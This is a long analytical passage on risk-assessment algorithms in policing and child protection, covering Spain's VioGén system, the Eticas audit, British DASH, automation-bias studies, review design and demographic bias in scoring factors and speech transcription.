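In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack at their home outside Madrid. VioGén rated her risk as low. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death. She had been tired during the police interview and wanted to get home, and her neighbours told the New York Times that no officer had interviewed them. She had a restraining order, but family and friends said her husband largely ignored it and moved to within 500 metres of her. Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*, reports that eight victims had a restraining order in force when they died.

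To see how often VioGén misjudges the risk beyond Hemid's case, the New York Times looked at reports that a Spanish judicial agency published in most years between 2010 and 2022. The reports gave the risk levels of 98 women later killed by a partner or former partner, and 55 of them (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk.

It would be a mistake to conclude that VioGén does worse than a coin toss, because the lower levels hold most of the cases:

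| | Negligible or low | Medium or above |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active cases, 2024 | 83% | 17% |
| Share of the 98 deaths | 56% | 44% |
| Share of deaths ÷ share of cases | 0.68 | 2.58 |

Women at the higher levels died at about 3.8 times the rate of the others (2.58 versus 0.68), so the score helps identify who is in danger. But most of the deaths were among women at the lower levels, whom the police had the least reason to watch.

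The comparison is rough because the deaths come from earlier years than the 83%. The share of active cases at medium or above was 5.8% in 2015 and 12.9% in 2021. Using the 2021 shares raises the ratio from about four to five, and using the 2015 shares raises it to nearly thirteen. The true ratio for the period is probably higher than four, but nobody can calculate it properly without the ministry's data. The ministry declined to give the New York Times the scores of all 247 women who had died after an assessment.

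Protection also makes the score look worse than it is, because it presumably prevents some of the deaths the score predicted. If protection prevents half of the deaths at medium and above, the ratio of four would have been nearly eight without it.

The ministry also objects to this kind of analysis because some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment, and in others the killer was a different partner. The second objection is fair, since VioGén assesses the danger from one particular man. The first is less convincing, because police are supposed to reassess active cases every few weeks or months. A killing long after the first assessment therefore raises the question of what the most recent score was, or why officers had stopped monitoring the case.

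Lowering the cut-off would not be an easy remedy. If the police gave medium-level protection to every woman now rated low risk, the number protected at that level or above would rise more than sixfold, from 17,074 to 106,553. Without more officers, patrols would be spread so thin that the women in most danger might be less protected.

Deaths are only part of the harm. According to the ministry's figures, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported that the man had harmed them again. If those rates applied to all the women at these two levels in 2024, roughly 6,000 to 11,000 of them would have reported further harm. This estimate excludes women who were harmed again but did not go back to the police.

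### The ministry's case

The Interior Ministry calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped to reduce violence against women. Its main evidence is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. It adds that about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence were killed by a partner after an assessment, and that such rare events are hard to predict.

The fall in repeat attacks is large, but Spain has no comparison group to show how much of it VioGén caused. The country also set up specialised courts, helplines and electronic tags over these years. Women may have become more willing to report milder violence, which would lower the rate even if VioGén had no effect. Withholding the system from some women to measure its effect would be hard to defend. Juanjo Medina, a researcher at the University of Seville who has studied VioGén, told the New York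 Times that its effectiveness remained unclear.

The 15% is also surprisingly close to the 14% for women at low risk. If the two figures measure the same thing, women whom the software rated low were almost as likely to be attacked again as the average woman in the system. The score may be poor at distinguishing lower risk from higher risk, or protection may have reduced the rate at the higher levels to about the same point, which would be a success. The published figures fit both explanations.

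Researchers who helped develop VioGén conducted most of its validation studies. The best-known result concerns the scale for predicting homicide, added in 2019. In the study behind the scale, the strongest warning signs were the man's suicide threats, recent money or work problems, and addiction in the victim. The scale flagged 84% of the cases that ended in homicide and correctly cleared 60% of the others. Of the cases it flagged, 19% were homicides.

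That last figure does not apply to daily police work. It implies that about one in ten cases in the study were homicides, whereas among all women who report violence the proportion is nearer to one in 3,300. The correction is similar to the one for Kent's oversampled cases. If the scale had performed equally well on all 814,000 women, it would have flagged about 207 of the 247 who died, along with about 325,000 who did not. About one in 1,600 flagged women would have died, compared with one in 12,000 of the rest.

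A warning is useful if death is eight times as likely in the cases that have it, but a supervisor who believed the 19% would badly misjudge what the warning meant. The software now adds a notice to the court file when it finds a combination of indicators that points to very serious or lethal violence. In May 2026, 12,711 active cases had such a notice, about four in five of the active cases rated medium risk or above. With so many, a judge can hardly use the notices to pick out the few cases that need attention today.

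### The Eticas audit

From 2018 onwards, Eticas asked the ministry for access to VioGén and offered to audit it confidentially and for free. After several meetings without getting access, it carried out an "adversarial" audit, one done from the outside without the system's data or code. Its partner was the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived abuse.

The first of the audit's two parts was a set of interviews with 31 women who had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021, supplemented by replies from seven lawyers. Over 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it straight after an attack, when they could not think clearly. One had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Another thought that VioGén calculated the distance in a restraining order. About 35% had not been told their risk level. The 2025 rules require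 officers to tell each woman her level and the main reasons for it.

Eticas acknowledges that the women may not be typical, because it found them through the foundation. But even a small sample can show how bad answers get into a form, and the 2025 instruction addresses several of the same problems. It recommends a private room, open questions and, if possible, no time limit.

For the second part, Eticas used a public record of homicides to find 126 women whose partners or former partners had killed them between 2009 and 2019 after an earlier police report. It had no risk scores for them, so it counted the women who had received a protection order as correctly identified and the rest as missed. By that measure, 71 of the 126 (56%) were missed.

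In the most widely quoted finding, 48 of the 100 victims with children had received an order, compared with only 6 of the 21 without children. Eticas put the gap at 44% and concluded that VioGén "systematically" gave lower scores to women without children.

The evidence does not support such a strong claim. Judges grant protection orders, and a judge might well be more willing to grant one when there are children in the home, whatever the score. None of the 13 homicide indicators concerns children. The 44% is the gap divided by the overall rate, and the gap itself is 19 percentage points (48% against 29%). The smaller group had only 21 women, and a standard test shows that if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. If two more of the 21 had received an order, the gap would have halved.

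The audit's most useful point is probably Eticas's recommendation that someone repeat the analysis on the ministry's data. The ministry has records of the scores, the answers and later incidents for hundreds of thousands of women, so it could quickly check the finding about children and publish the result.

The audit also shows that any score can cover only a minority of these killings. About 73% of the women killed in the regions and years it studied had never reported the man to the police. The ministry's figures are similar. VioGén had assessed 247 of the 990 women killed since 2007.

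### Basque and British alternatives

The Basque police use a different scale, the EPV-R, which psychologists designed to predict severe violence specifically. It has 20 items with different weights, and both police and judges see the result. In *Judging the Algorithm*, Ana Valdivia, Cari Hyde-Vaamonde and Julián García-Marcos examine the scale from the perspective of a judge who received these scores. They argue that judges have too little training to know how much to rely on a score. The Escarraman case suggests that this problem also exists outside the Basque Country.

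British police have mostly relied on DASH, a list of 27 questions about domestic abuse, stalking and "honour-based" violence. The officer asks the questions and then grades the risk as standard, medium or high. No formula produces the grade, so DASH leaves officers far more discretion than VioGén does.

*Dashing Hopes?* (Turner, Medina and Brown, 2019) compared the forms from a large police force with what later happened to the victims. Officers were bad at identifying victims at high risk, and the answers to individual questions were at best weakly related to further abuse. The poor results were therefore partly due to the form, or to how officers filled it in, and not just to the final grade.

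*Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) then tested machine learning on the same kind of records. Officers' grades were less accurate than a rule based only on the overall rate of repeat violence. Such a rule can easily do well on accuracy, as it did in Kent. The more serious problem is that the grades also missed about as many dangerous cases as the rule did.

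A model built on the DASH answers did better if a missed case counted as worse than a false alarm. A model built on two years of criminal history did better still, and adding the DASH answers barely improved it. Grogger and colleagues suggested ranking incoming calls by criminal history, then using a more sensitive questionnaire to screen out false alarms.

In 2025 Britain was reassessing DASH. The College of Policing had already developed DARA, a questionnaire for the first officers to arrive. It is shorter than DASH and puts more emphasis on controlling behaviour.

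If the police relied on their own records, a frightened victim would not have to give a perfect account. But this would work best for women whose partners the police already know. Hemid had never called the police or reported her husband before the attack in January 2022, and Escarraman's husband had no criminal record. In cases like theirs, the interview may be the only evidence of danger the police have.

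## Reviewing the tool's advice: what officers do with it

Spanish officers leave about 95% of VioGén's scores unchanged, but that figure does not measure how much the software influences them. Researchers have made three competing predictions about how officials use a tool's advice. Officials may defer to it even when they have good reason to doubt it. They may ignore it and decide as they did before. Or they may follow it when it agrees with them and find reasons to reject it when it doesn't.

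A high rate of agreement between assessors and the tool does not show how much the assessors rely on it. Suppose an assessor working without software would file 90 of 100 assault reports and allocate the other ten, and the tool makes the same recommendation for each report. The two will agree on every report, whether the assessor trusts the tool completely or never looks at it. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers need cases where the assessor and the tool disagree, or where the tool is wrong and the assessor could have noticed.

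### From the cockpit to the crime desk

The prediction that people will defer to automated advice comes largely from aviation. Mosier and colleagues (1992) put pilots through a simulated engine fire. Of those using an automated checklist, 75% followed its wrong advice to shut down the engine that was not burning, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. Of those using a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) recount this experiment and describe how researchers have since explained such errors.

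One explanation, argued by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, is that people save effort by relying on an automated prompt instead of looking for information and weighing it. Parasuraman and Manzey put more emphasis on excessive trust in the system. Both accounts cover errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

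An assessor makes an error of commission if the tool marks a report "file" and she files it even though the complainant named a witness. She makes an error of omission if the tool raises no alert about domestic abuse and she overlooks that the victim and the attacker share an address. Omission is probably the bigger danger with low-ranked reports, because a low rank, much like a missing alert, puts nothing on the screen to draw her attention.

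Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, the person doesn't consult contrary evidence that is easy to reach. In the strong form, the person sees the evidence and follows the system anyway. The two forms need different fixes. An assessor who doesn't open the file needs time and a reason to open it, while one who reads about the witness and still defers may need more confidence, or a supervisor who doesn't treat every override as a mistake.

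According to Parasuraman and Manzey, automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. It is also stronger when the system does not show users a confidence level for each case, and it varies with workload, time pressure and how the organisation assigns accountability. A tool that recommends "file" to staff at a busy desk, without showing a confidence level, meets several of these conditions.

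Jovchevski and colleagues would not count every reviewer error as automation bias. They argue that when an employer sets an unreasonable workload, the resulting errors can fall outside the concept. A force that allows its reviewers 30 seconds per report should therefore not blame their psychology when they miss things.

### What police officers do in experiments

The most direct police experiment suggests that officers do not simply defer to AI advice. *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested 124 Dutch officers with a mock AI system that predicted offenders' escape routes. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose between two places to go to help cut off the suspect. The researchers had interviewed police beforehand to find which place officers would naturally favour. Cash machine robbers, for example, usually escape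 by motorway in fast cars. The system recommended either that place or the other, with or without an explanation.

Across 294 completed scenarios, officers trusted advice more when it matched police intuition, by a statistically significant 0.38 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations had no significant effect. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it, and Selten and colleagues concluded that officers follow AI when it confirms what they already think.

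The evidence that officers follow advice more often when it matches their intuition is fairly thin. Even counterintuitive advice scored between 4.7 and 5.0 for trust, above the middle of the scale. Each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of following the advice by about 1.28, so a difference of 0.38 points between the two kinds of advice would multiply the odds by only about 1.10. If 70% of officers followed counterintuitive advice, about 72% would be expected to follow intuitive advice. The main tests did not compare those two rates directly. Selten and colleagues also left out of their analysis a group that received no recommendation. A comparison with that group might have shown how often the advice changed officers' choices.

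*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the finding on explanations. In the study, 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 laypeople chose crime hotspots with the help of a predictive policing system. Some saw explanations in text, some in pictures and some in both. The combined version made the retired officers trust the system more but did not improve their decisions. No version helped participants to trust the system when it was right and doubt it when it was wrong. Twelve officers are too few to settle much, but the results count against the hope that explanations will make human review work.

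American police and legal professionals seem more willing to take an algorithm's advice than they admit. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,019 people who had worked in law enforcement or the law. When forecasting reoffending, participants gave an algorithm's advice more weight than advice from their peers or from an experienced judge. When deciding on warrants, they relied on facial recognition more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. When deciding sentence lengths, for which such tools are still rare, they used an algorithm's advice about as much as a judge's, but preferred advice from prosecutors or an experienced probation officer.

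The same people expressed misgivings about AI in their written answers. A force should therefore not assume that staff who express scepticism in a survey will check the tool's advice carefully.

### Dutch fraud assessors at work

Experiments with invented cases may not show what people do in their actual work. Soares (2021) outlined an ethnographic study of the Dutch police department that processes reports of online fraud with a tool called Intelligent Crime Reporting. The completed research found that assessors ignored the algorithm's advice about individual reports and relied on their own professional judgement. But they used the software's structured data, which saved them administrative work and left more time for difficult assessments.

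The software could still influence staff in this case, even though they appear to ignore its advice. If it sorts a complainant's story into fields, the assessor starts from those fields and can overlook a fact the software left out, even without reading the advice. A force that measures only how often staff accept the recommendation would not detect this.

The result also complicates the case for buying the tool. A department that buys it for its advice may instead benefit from the form that comes with it, which a simpler product could perhaps have supplied.

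### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence is more worrying when the advice confirms a prejudice. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for selective adherence and automation bias in three Dutch experiments with a total of 2,854 people.

Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

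| Experiment | Followed the score: algorithm | Followed the score: human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2: 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3: 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people in every group overrode the score. In the first two experiments, it made no significant difference whether an algorithm or a person had produced the score, and the civil servants trusted the algorithm significantly less.

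This is good evidence against the strong form of automation bias, at least for people new to a tool. It is not very informative about the weak form, because the contrary evidence was in the same small table as the score, so nobody had to look for it. An assessor at a police desk may have to open an attachment or ring the complainant to find the fact that contradicts the software.

The second experiment tested for selective adherence by giving the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the low score against the teacher with the Moroccan name, compared with 8.6% for the Dutch name. The difference was barely significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042) and not significant on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083).

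The breakdown by source makes the result harder to apply to software. Almost all the gap came from participants who thought human experts had produced the score (12.9% against 6.2%). Among those who thought it came from an algorithm, the gap was one percentage point (11.6% against 10.6%). The difference between the two groups' gaps was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reasonably conclude that they found no sign of algorithms making the bias worse, but the experiment also provides only weak evidence that people follow algorithms selectively at all.

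The third experiment found the reverse. Civil servants of Dutch descent were less likely to follow the score against the teacher with the Moroccan name (5.0%) than against the one with the Dutch name (8.3%). The survey ran in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused families, many with dual nationality, of fraud. Staff had checked the flagged applications by hand, and the data protection authority found that both the algorithm's selection and the staff's investigations were discriminatory.

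Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the civil servants were sincerely reacting to the scandal, which about a third mentioned when asked for an example of government algorithms. But they acknowledge that participants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially since a panel with links to the government had invited them. If the scandal made officials more careful, nobody knows how long the effect lasted. The tax officials in the scandal were also human reviewers, and they did not stop the discrimination.

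Some evidence of selective adherence comes from American courts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite research in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a low risk score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. They also cite experiments by Yiling Chen and Ben Green in which laypeople followed an algorithm more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

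A police force could check its own records for the same pattern by comparing how often staff override a "file" recommendation for different groups of complainants whose reports have the same score. The overall override rate could look acceptable even if reviewers keep one group's reports open and leave another's closed.

### Child-protection hotlines

The closest well-studied parallel to police triage is child protection in the United States. Agency staff receive often incomplete reports of abuse or neglect and must decide which to investigate. They cannot visit every family, and a family they don't visit may never learn that anyone reported it.

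In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where child welfare teams discussed 207 reports. For some reports, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Staff were supposed to discuss the case and reach a view before looking at the score.

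Staff did not defer to the score. When it matched their view, they said so and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question a score that matched the team's view. Staff found scores in the middle of the range useless. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said about a 12. When a score contradicted their view, they generally explained it away by arguing that it gave too much weight to a family's history or to certain factors, such as alcohol, or that it didn't account for context. One team decided not to investigate despite a score of 19.

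The score changed only two decisions, both from closing the report to taking further action. One report, scored 16, was of possible physical abuse. The other, scored 20, alleged sexual abuse, and the score made a member of staff uncomfortable with leaving the family alone. The researchers found no statistical link between the scores and the teams' decisions, but the estimate was imprecise enough that the odds of an investigation could have been three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1.

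The transcripts fit the prediction that people follow advice when they already agree with it, but they don't show that staff were wrong to resist the tool's advice. Staff correctly pointed out that the tool had no information about the new allegation, and the researchers did not examine what later happened to the children.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, examined this in a randomised trial of a very similar tool in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to have their cases decided with or without a score available. A team of about five people made each decision. One member read the allegation aloud, the team looked at the score if there was one, and they talked until they agreed. Staff did not have to consult the score, but did so in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

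Hospital records show the children with scores did better. An index of hospital visits associated with abuse and neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, or about 34 per 1,000 children, although this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). Teams investigated about the same share of children as before, and no more of those with high scores.

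None of the three predictions quite explains this. Staff did not follow the score mechanically, but it seems to have improved their decisions. Based on the teams' notes, Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on recent changes. They also estimate that staff with the tool did better than the algorithm would have alone.

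The result is promising but not overwhelming. The researchers had specified the separate hospital outcomes in advance but not the index that combined them, and a simpler count of harmful visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.100). For 11% of the children assigned to have a score, a technical fault kept staff from seeing it. These children did no better than the control group, which supports the finding.

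The trial also gives some evidence against selective adherence. Without scores, staff investigated Black children with below-average risk at a rate 60 percentage points higher than the rate for other children at similar risk. With scores, the rates were similar. Only 170 Black children took part, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how hotline staff responded when a software fault caused their tool to miscalculate some of the scores it showed them. Overall, decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the tool was introduced. But staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, which probably made some of the wrong scores look odd.

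That ability may depend on experience. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that less experienced hotline workers made decisions closer to the scores than did senior staff who had made such decisions before the tool existed. But Jovchevski and colleagues mention a study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Still, a force with high staff turnover may soon have no assessors who have ever decided without the software, so it would be sensible to have new staff practise on reports without it first.

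### How far this applies to the police

Officers triaging crime reports probably also accept a tool's advice when it matches their own judgment and explain it away when it doesn't, since the Dutch officers did this to a mild degree. The benefits in Grimon and Mills's trial are less likely to carry over to crime-report triage.

The first obstacle is time. The teams in Douglas County spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, which is an hour of staff time for a team of five. A desk assessor with a queue of minor assaults works alone and much faster. Eiermann and colleagues note that law enforcement officers decide more quickly and spontaneously than child protection workers, who follow more structured procedures and whose supervisors sometimes review their decisions.

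The tools also differ in how much they add to what the user already knows. The Colorado scores summarised years of family history and left the new allegation to the staff, so each assessment covered information that the other lacked. Kent's assault tool calculates its score from eight answers that the user has just entered, so it gives the assessor no new facts, though it can weigh those answers more consistently than a person would. VioGén is in between, because most of its answers come from an interview but an officer may know things that the questionnaire doesn't cover.

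Reviewers are also likely to fear different mistakes in different cases. In Douglas County, both changes of mind were towards investigating, and Eiermann and colleagues suggest that staff with scores worried more about missing a child in danger. An officer reviewing a danger score for a threatened woman may feel the same, but one reviewing a low-scoring report of a punch outside a pub has less reason to fear closing the case. Allocating it for investigation would also add to a colleague's workload.

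Language models could again change how officers respond to a tool's advice, but recent research has concentrated on the models' answers. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (2026) describes a test that used 1,602 official South Korean police manuals as a reference, with police experts among the judges. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) covers eleven models. Such tests help a force choose a model, but they don't show what officers will do with its advice.

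Officers may defer more to a language model than to a risk score. Child-protection staff could dismiss a score because it did not take the allegation into account. A language model can process the whole report and write a fluent reason for closing it. If the model also writes the summary that the reviewer works from, the reviewer may never see a fact that contradicts that reason. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) lists cultural misinterpretation of language among the problems with using these models in policing, and a reviewer cannot correct the model's misreading of a phrase if the summary omits that phrase.

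Experience with good tools may have a similar effect. Both Selten's team and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that their participants, unlike pilots, had little practice with reliable systems. As a tool makes fewer mistakes, reviewers have more reason to trust it and fewer chances to practise spotting its errors.

### Why low-ranked reports are hard to check

In the test of Kent's tool, about one in 25 low-ranked reports was a missed case. Nearly all the closures a reviewer of such reports sees are therefore correct. If she checks 20 reports, there is a 44% chance that none is a missed case.

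The usual performance measures suit this work badly, as a hypothetical example shows. Two reviewers each check 1,000 low-ranked reports, of which 40 are missed cases. One agrees with the tool every time. The other reads carefully, catches half of the missed cases and needlessly reopens 5% of the correct closures. The first reviewer makes 40 errors and the second makes 68, although only the second finds any missed cases.

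| | Always agrees | Reads carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases caught, out of 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Correct closures reopened, out of 960 | 0 | 48 |
| Share of all decisions that were right | 96.0% | 93.2% |
| Share of overrides that were right | – | 29% |

Kent's cut-off implied that one missed case was about as bad as seven needless allocations. By that standard, the careful reviewer's overrides do much more good than harm, because they led to only 2.4 needless investigations for each missed case she caught. But she has the lower accuracy, and seven in ten of her overrides lead nowhere, so a manager who looked at those two figures might well tell her to trust the tool more.

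Her own experience will also make her more likely to agree with the tool. Officers complain about needless investigations but nobody reports a missed case, so over the months she will learn a lot about her needless overrides and almost nothing about the cases she let through. Even a conscientious person could then conclude that the tool is nearly always right and that checking it is a waste of time.

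Reading 1,000 reports at two minutes each also takes more than 33 hours, or about 1 hour 40 minutes for each missed case caught. A force that doesn't have time to read every report properly might do better to review fewer, concentrating on those just below the cut-off or those where a mistake would be most harmful.

### Designing the review

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend adding deliberate friction, such as software that prompts users to reflect on a decision or shows them reasons to doubt the system's advice. A police force could do this in several ways, some better supported by evidence than others.

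In one design, the reviewer reads the report and enters "allocate" or "file" before the tool's advice appears. This should prevent the weak form of automation bias, because the reviewer has no advice to rely on yet. It also gives the force a record of how often the advice changed a decision, and in which direction, which an acceptance rate cannot show.

The Douglas County transcripts come closest to a test, and they suggest a drawback, since teams seldom changed their minds in response to the score once they had made a decision. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams saw the score before they deliberated, and the children did better. But that trial was much larger and measured different things, and the Douglas County staff were new to their tool and poorly informed about it, so the order may not explain the different results. A police force could test this by randomising the order.

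Kent's tool shows users its recommendation on whether to allocate a case, but not the score. It may be better to show the score and hide the recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey associated automation bias with specific recommendations and with not knowing how confident the system is, and a recommendation to file a case, shown without a score, combines the two. But the teams in Douglas County found middling scores useless, so a score alone may not help much.

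A stricter version would hide both the score and the advice from a second reviewer, so that their opinion is independent. The force could do this for a sample of reports, since doing it for all of them would lose most of the time the tool saves. Grimon and Mills compared teams that saw a score with teams that did not, but none of the studies described here tested showing a recommendation without its score.

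**Asking for reasons when people agree.** If staff have to give a reason only when they override the tool, agreeing becomes the quickest way through the queue. De-Arteaga and colleagues' findings suggest that people still correct some errors despite this sort of obstacle, but it may deter a tired assessor who has only a mild doubt.

Asking for a reason every time would treat the two choices equally, but staff might paste in the same sentence each time. The Colorado teams also easily produced reasons for what they already thought. A narrower question, such as "What is the strongest lead in this report?", might work better because the reviewer has to open the report to answer it. This is a guess, since these studies did not test it either.

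A force could plant reports with known answers in the queue, including some that the tool wrongly ranked low, and count how many the reviewers catch. This would give reviewers the feedback they lack, because anyone who let a wrongly ranked report through could find out the same day. Managers could also judge reviewers by how many of the tool's misses they catch, so the careful reviewer in the example would get credit.

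The lead in a test case has to be in the original report. A filed case that the force solved only because the victim later brought in new footage would make a poor test, because the reviewer could not have known about the footage. The test must also prevent staff from contacting the person named in a test case by mistake, and it should not make real complainants wait longer.

The results also need careful interpretation. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted cases, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, and at one planted case a day, 20 cases would take four working weeks. Figures for a whole team would be more useful, because if the team caught 60 of 100 planted cases, the plausible range would narrow to about 50% to 70%. That is precise enough to show whether the review is catching most of the tool's mistakes.

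## Checking who is ranked low

An overall error rate cannot show whose cases are missed. A review team that catches 60 of 100 planted cases may still miss most of those from people who speak little English, or from women who waited a year before calling the police. Some factors in Kent's assault formula are much more common in reports from some groups than from others, even though the formula does not mention race, sex or nationality.

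### Four neutral-looking factors

Kent's formula strongly favours crimes reported within 28 days, but victims of sexual offences often take far longer to report them. ONS, the national statistics office, reports in *Sexual offences prevalence and trends* (2025) that 20% of the sexual offences police recorded in the year to March 2025 had happened more than 12 months before they were recorded, based on a subset of forces. For 54.7% of people who had experienced rape or assault by penetration since the age of 16, the attacker was a partner or former partner. A victim who depends on her attacker for a home or a visa has a reason to delay reporting.

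Ranking a report lower because it names no suspect favours people who know their attacker over people attacked by strangers. Police closed only 1.8% of violent offences related to domestic abuse for lack of a suspect, compared with 19.5% of other violent offences. This factor probably also disadvantages newcomers who don't know their neighbours' names.

**No support for prosecution.** Victims did not support further action in 58.4% of violent offences related to domestic abuse, against 36.9% of other violence, according to the Home Office. Women were the victims in 71.6% of all domestic abuse-related crimes in ONS data from 34 forces. Yet the charge rate was slightly higher for domestic violence (7.3%, against 5.7% for other violence), perhaps because police nearly always know who the suspect is. One factor can offset another, so a force has to test the whole score.

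**Little physical evidence**

A model trained on past robbery outcomes would tend to rank a robbed shop above a robbed person. In the year to March 2026, police charged someone in 18.7% of business robberies but only 6.2% of personal robberies. Shops often have cameras and staff who witness the crime, while a person robbed on an unlit path may have neither cameras nor witnesses. Cameras are probably not the whole explanation, because victims of personal robbery also more often declined to support further action (22.4% against 14.0%).

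Kent's published model does not cover domestic abuse, sexual offences or robbery, so these figures only show what could happen if a force used similar factors more widely.

### What "does not support" can mean

The official codes reveal little about why a victim did not support a case. According to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales technical annex*, outcome 14 covers a victim who "declines or is unable" to help police identify an offender. Outcome 16 applies when police have a named suspect and covers both victims who never supported action and those who later withdrew their support. A model trained on these codes cannot distinguish a woman who wanted only a warning for her husband from one who feared deportation.

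The N8 Policing Research Partnership's *OUTCOMES* looked at why cases involving racially minoritised women who had experienced domestic abuse ended in outcome 16. Researchers from three universities spoke to 17 survivors, 26 police officers and staff, and 16 people from voluntary organisations in three English force areas. The women described mistrust of the police, racism, pressure from relatives and fear that the abuse would get worse. One said that a partner might die in custody if she called the police. Language barriers and immigration status also led women to delay contact or withdraw support, and some refuges would not take women whose immigration status barred them from public funds.

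Police described some problems they had caused and others they could not control. Interpreters were slow to arrive, and one victim ran out of the room because the interpreter had a connection to the perpetrator. The women were more willing to support an investigation when they had help from someone who understood their situation. This supports the objection that Kent's formula gives a victim's first answer too much weight.

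The study cannot show how common each reason is. Some of the 17 women had not withdrawn support, and the researchers did not record how many had. They also dropped a planned survey because they and the forces feared that contacting victims could put them at risk.

### Accents, dialects and fluency

Software that transcribes calls can put some callers at a disadvantage before anyone scores the evidence. The usual measure of its accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a percentage of the words spoken.

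The most relevant British test comes from a bank. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) recorded 90 people reading out queries about their spending, then added noise, echo and telephone-quality distortion. In ten of the eleven systems tested, average error rates differed by no more than 3.3 percentage points between accent groups. The eleventh had an error rate of 22.2% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for everyone else. It was processing speech in one-second pieces, and when the same model could use the whole recording, its error rate for Scottish speakers was 11.4%. A force could therefore create an accent gap by choosing a setting that gives faster replies.

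The effect of a transcription error also depends on which words are wrong. Some systems transcribed "60 days" as "six" or "sixteen", and the assistant then confidently answered the wrong question. In a crime report, confusing "sixteen days ago" with "sixty days ago" would move a case across Kent's 28-day threshold.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) found larger gaps in American speech. All nine systems tested made the most errors for Black speakers, although everyone read the same sentences. The most accurate system had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. One widely used model also invented words when it transcribed Indian-accented speech, turning "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens". This reads like normal English, so a call handler checking the transcript might not notice the error.

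Silences can also raise the error rate, and a frightened caller may well pause to listen for someone at the door. When the researchers inserted a pause a quarter as long as the recording, a smaller model's error rate rose about fourfold for African-accented speakers but barely changed for Canadians.

Some systems fail to recognise that the caller is speaking English. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that one small model correctly identified the language for 98.2% of samples from speakers with an English accent, 91.8% from Welsh speakers and 61.4% from Malaysian speakers. *TRIDENT* (2025), which proposes a triage system for Caribbean emergency calls, cites an error rate of 89% for Jamaican Patois, falling to 30% after researchers trained the software on Caribbean speech. It also warns that callers under stress may slip into heavier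 dialect, so tests on calm speech can make the software look better than it is. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that a system's error rate leaves out speakers of any language the system does not attempt to process.

A perfect transcript would not remove the problem, because language models can respond differently to the same content when it is worded differently. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English and rewrote them in other dialects. For Singaporean and African American English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 percentage points on one set of questions and 7 to 20 on another. The test included small and older models, so current models may do better.

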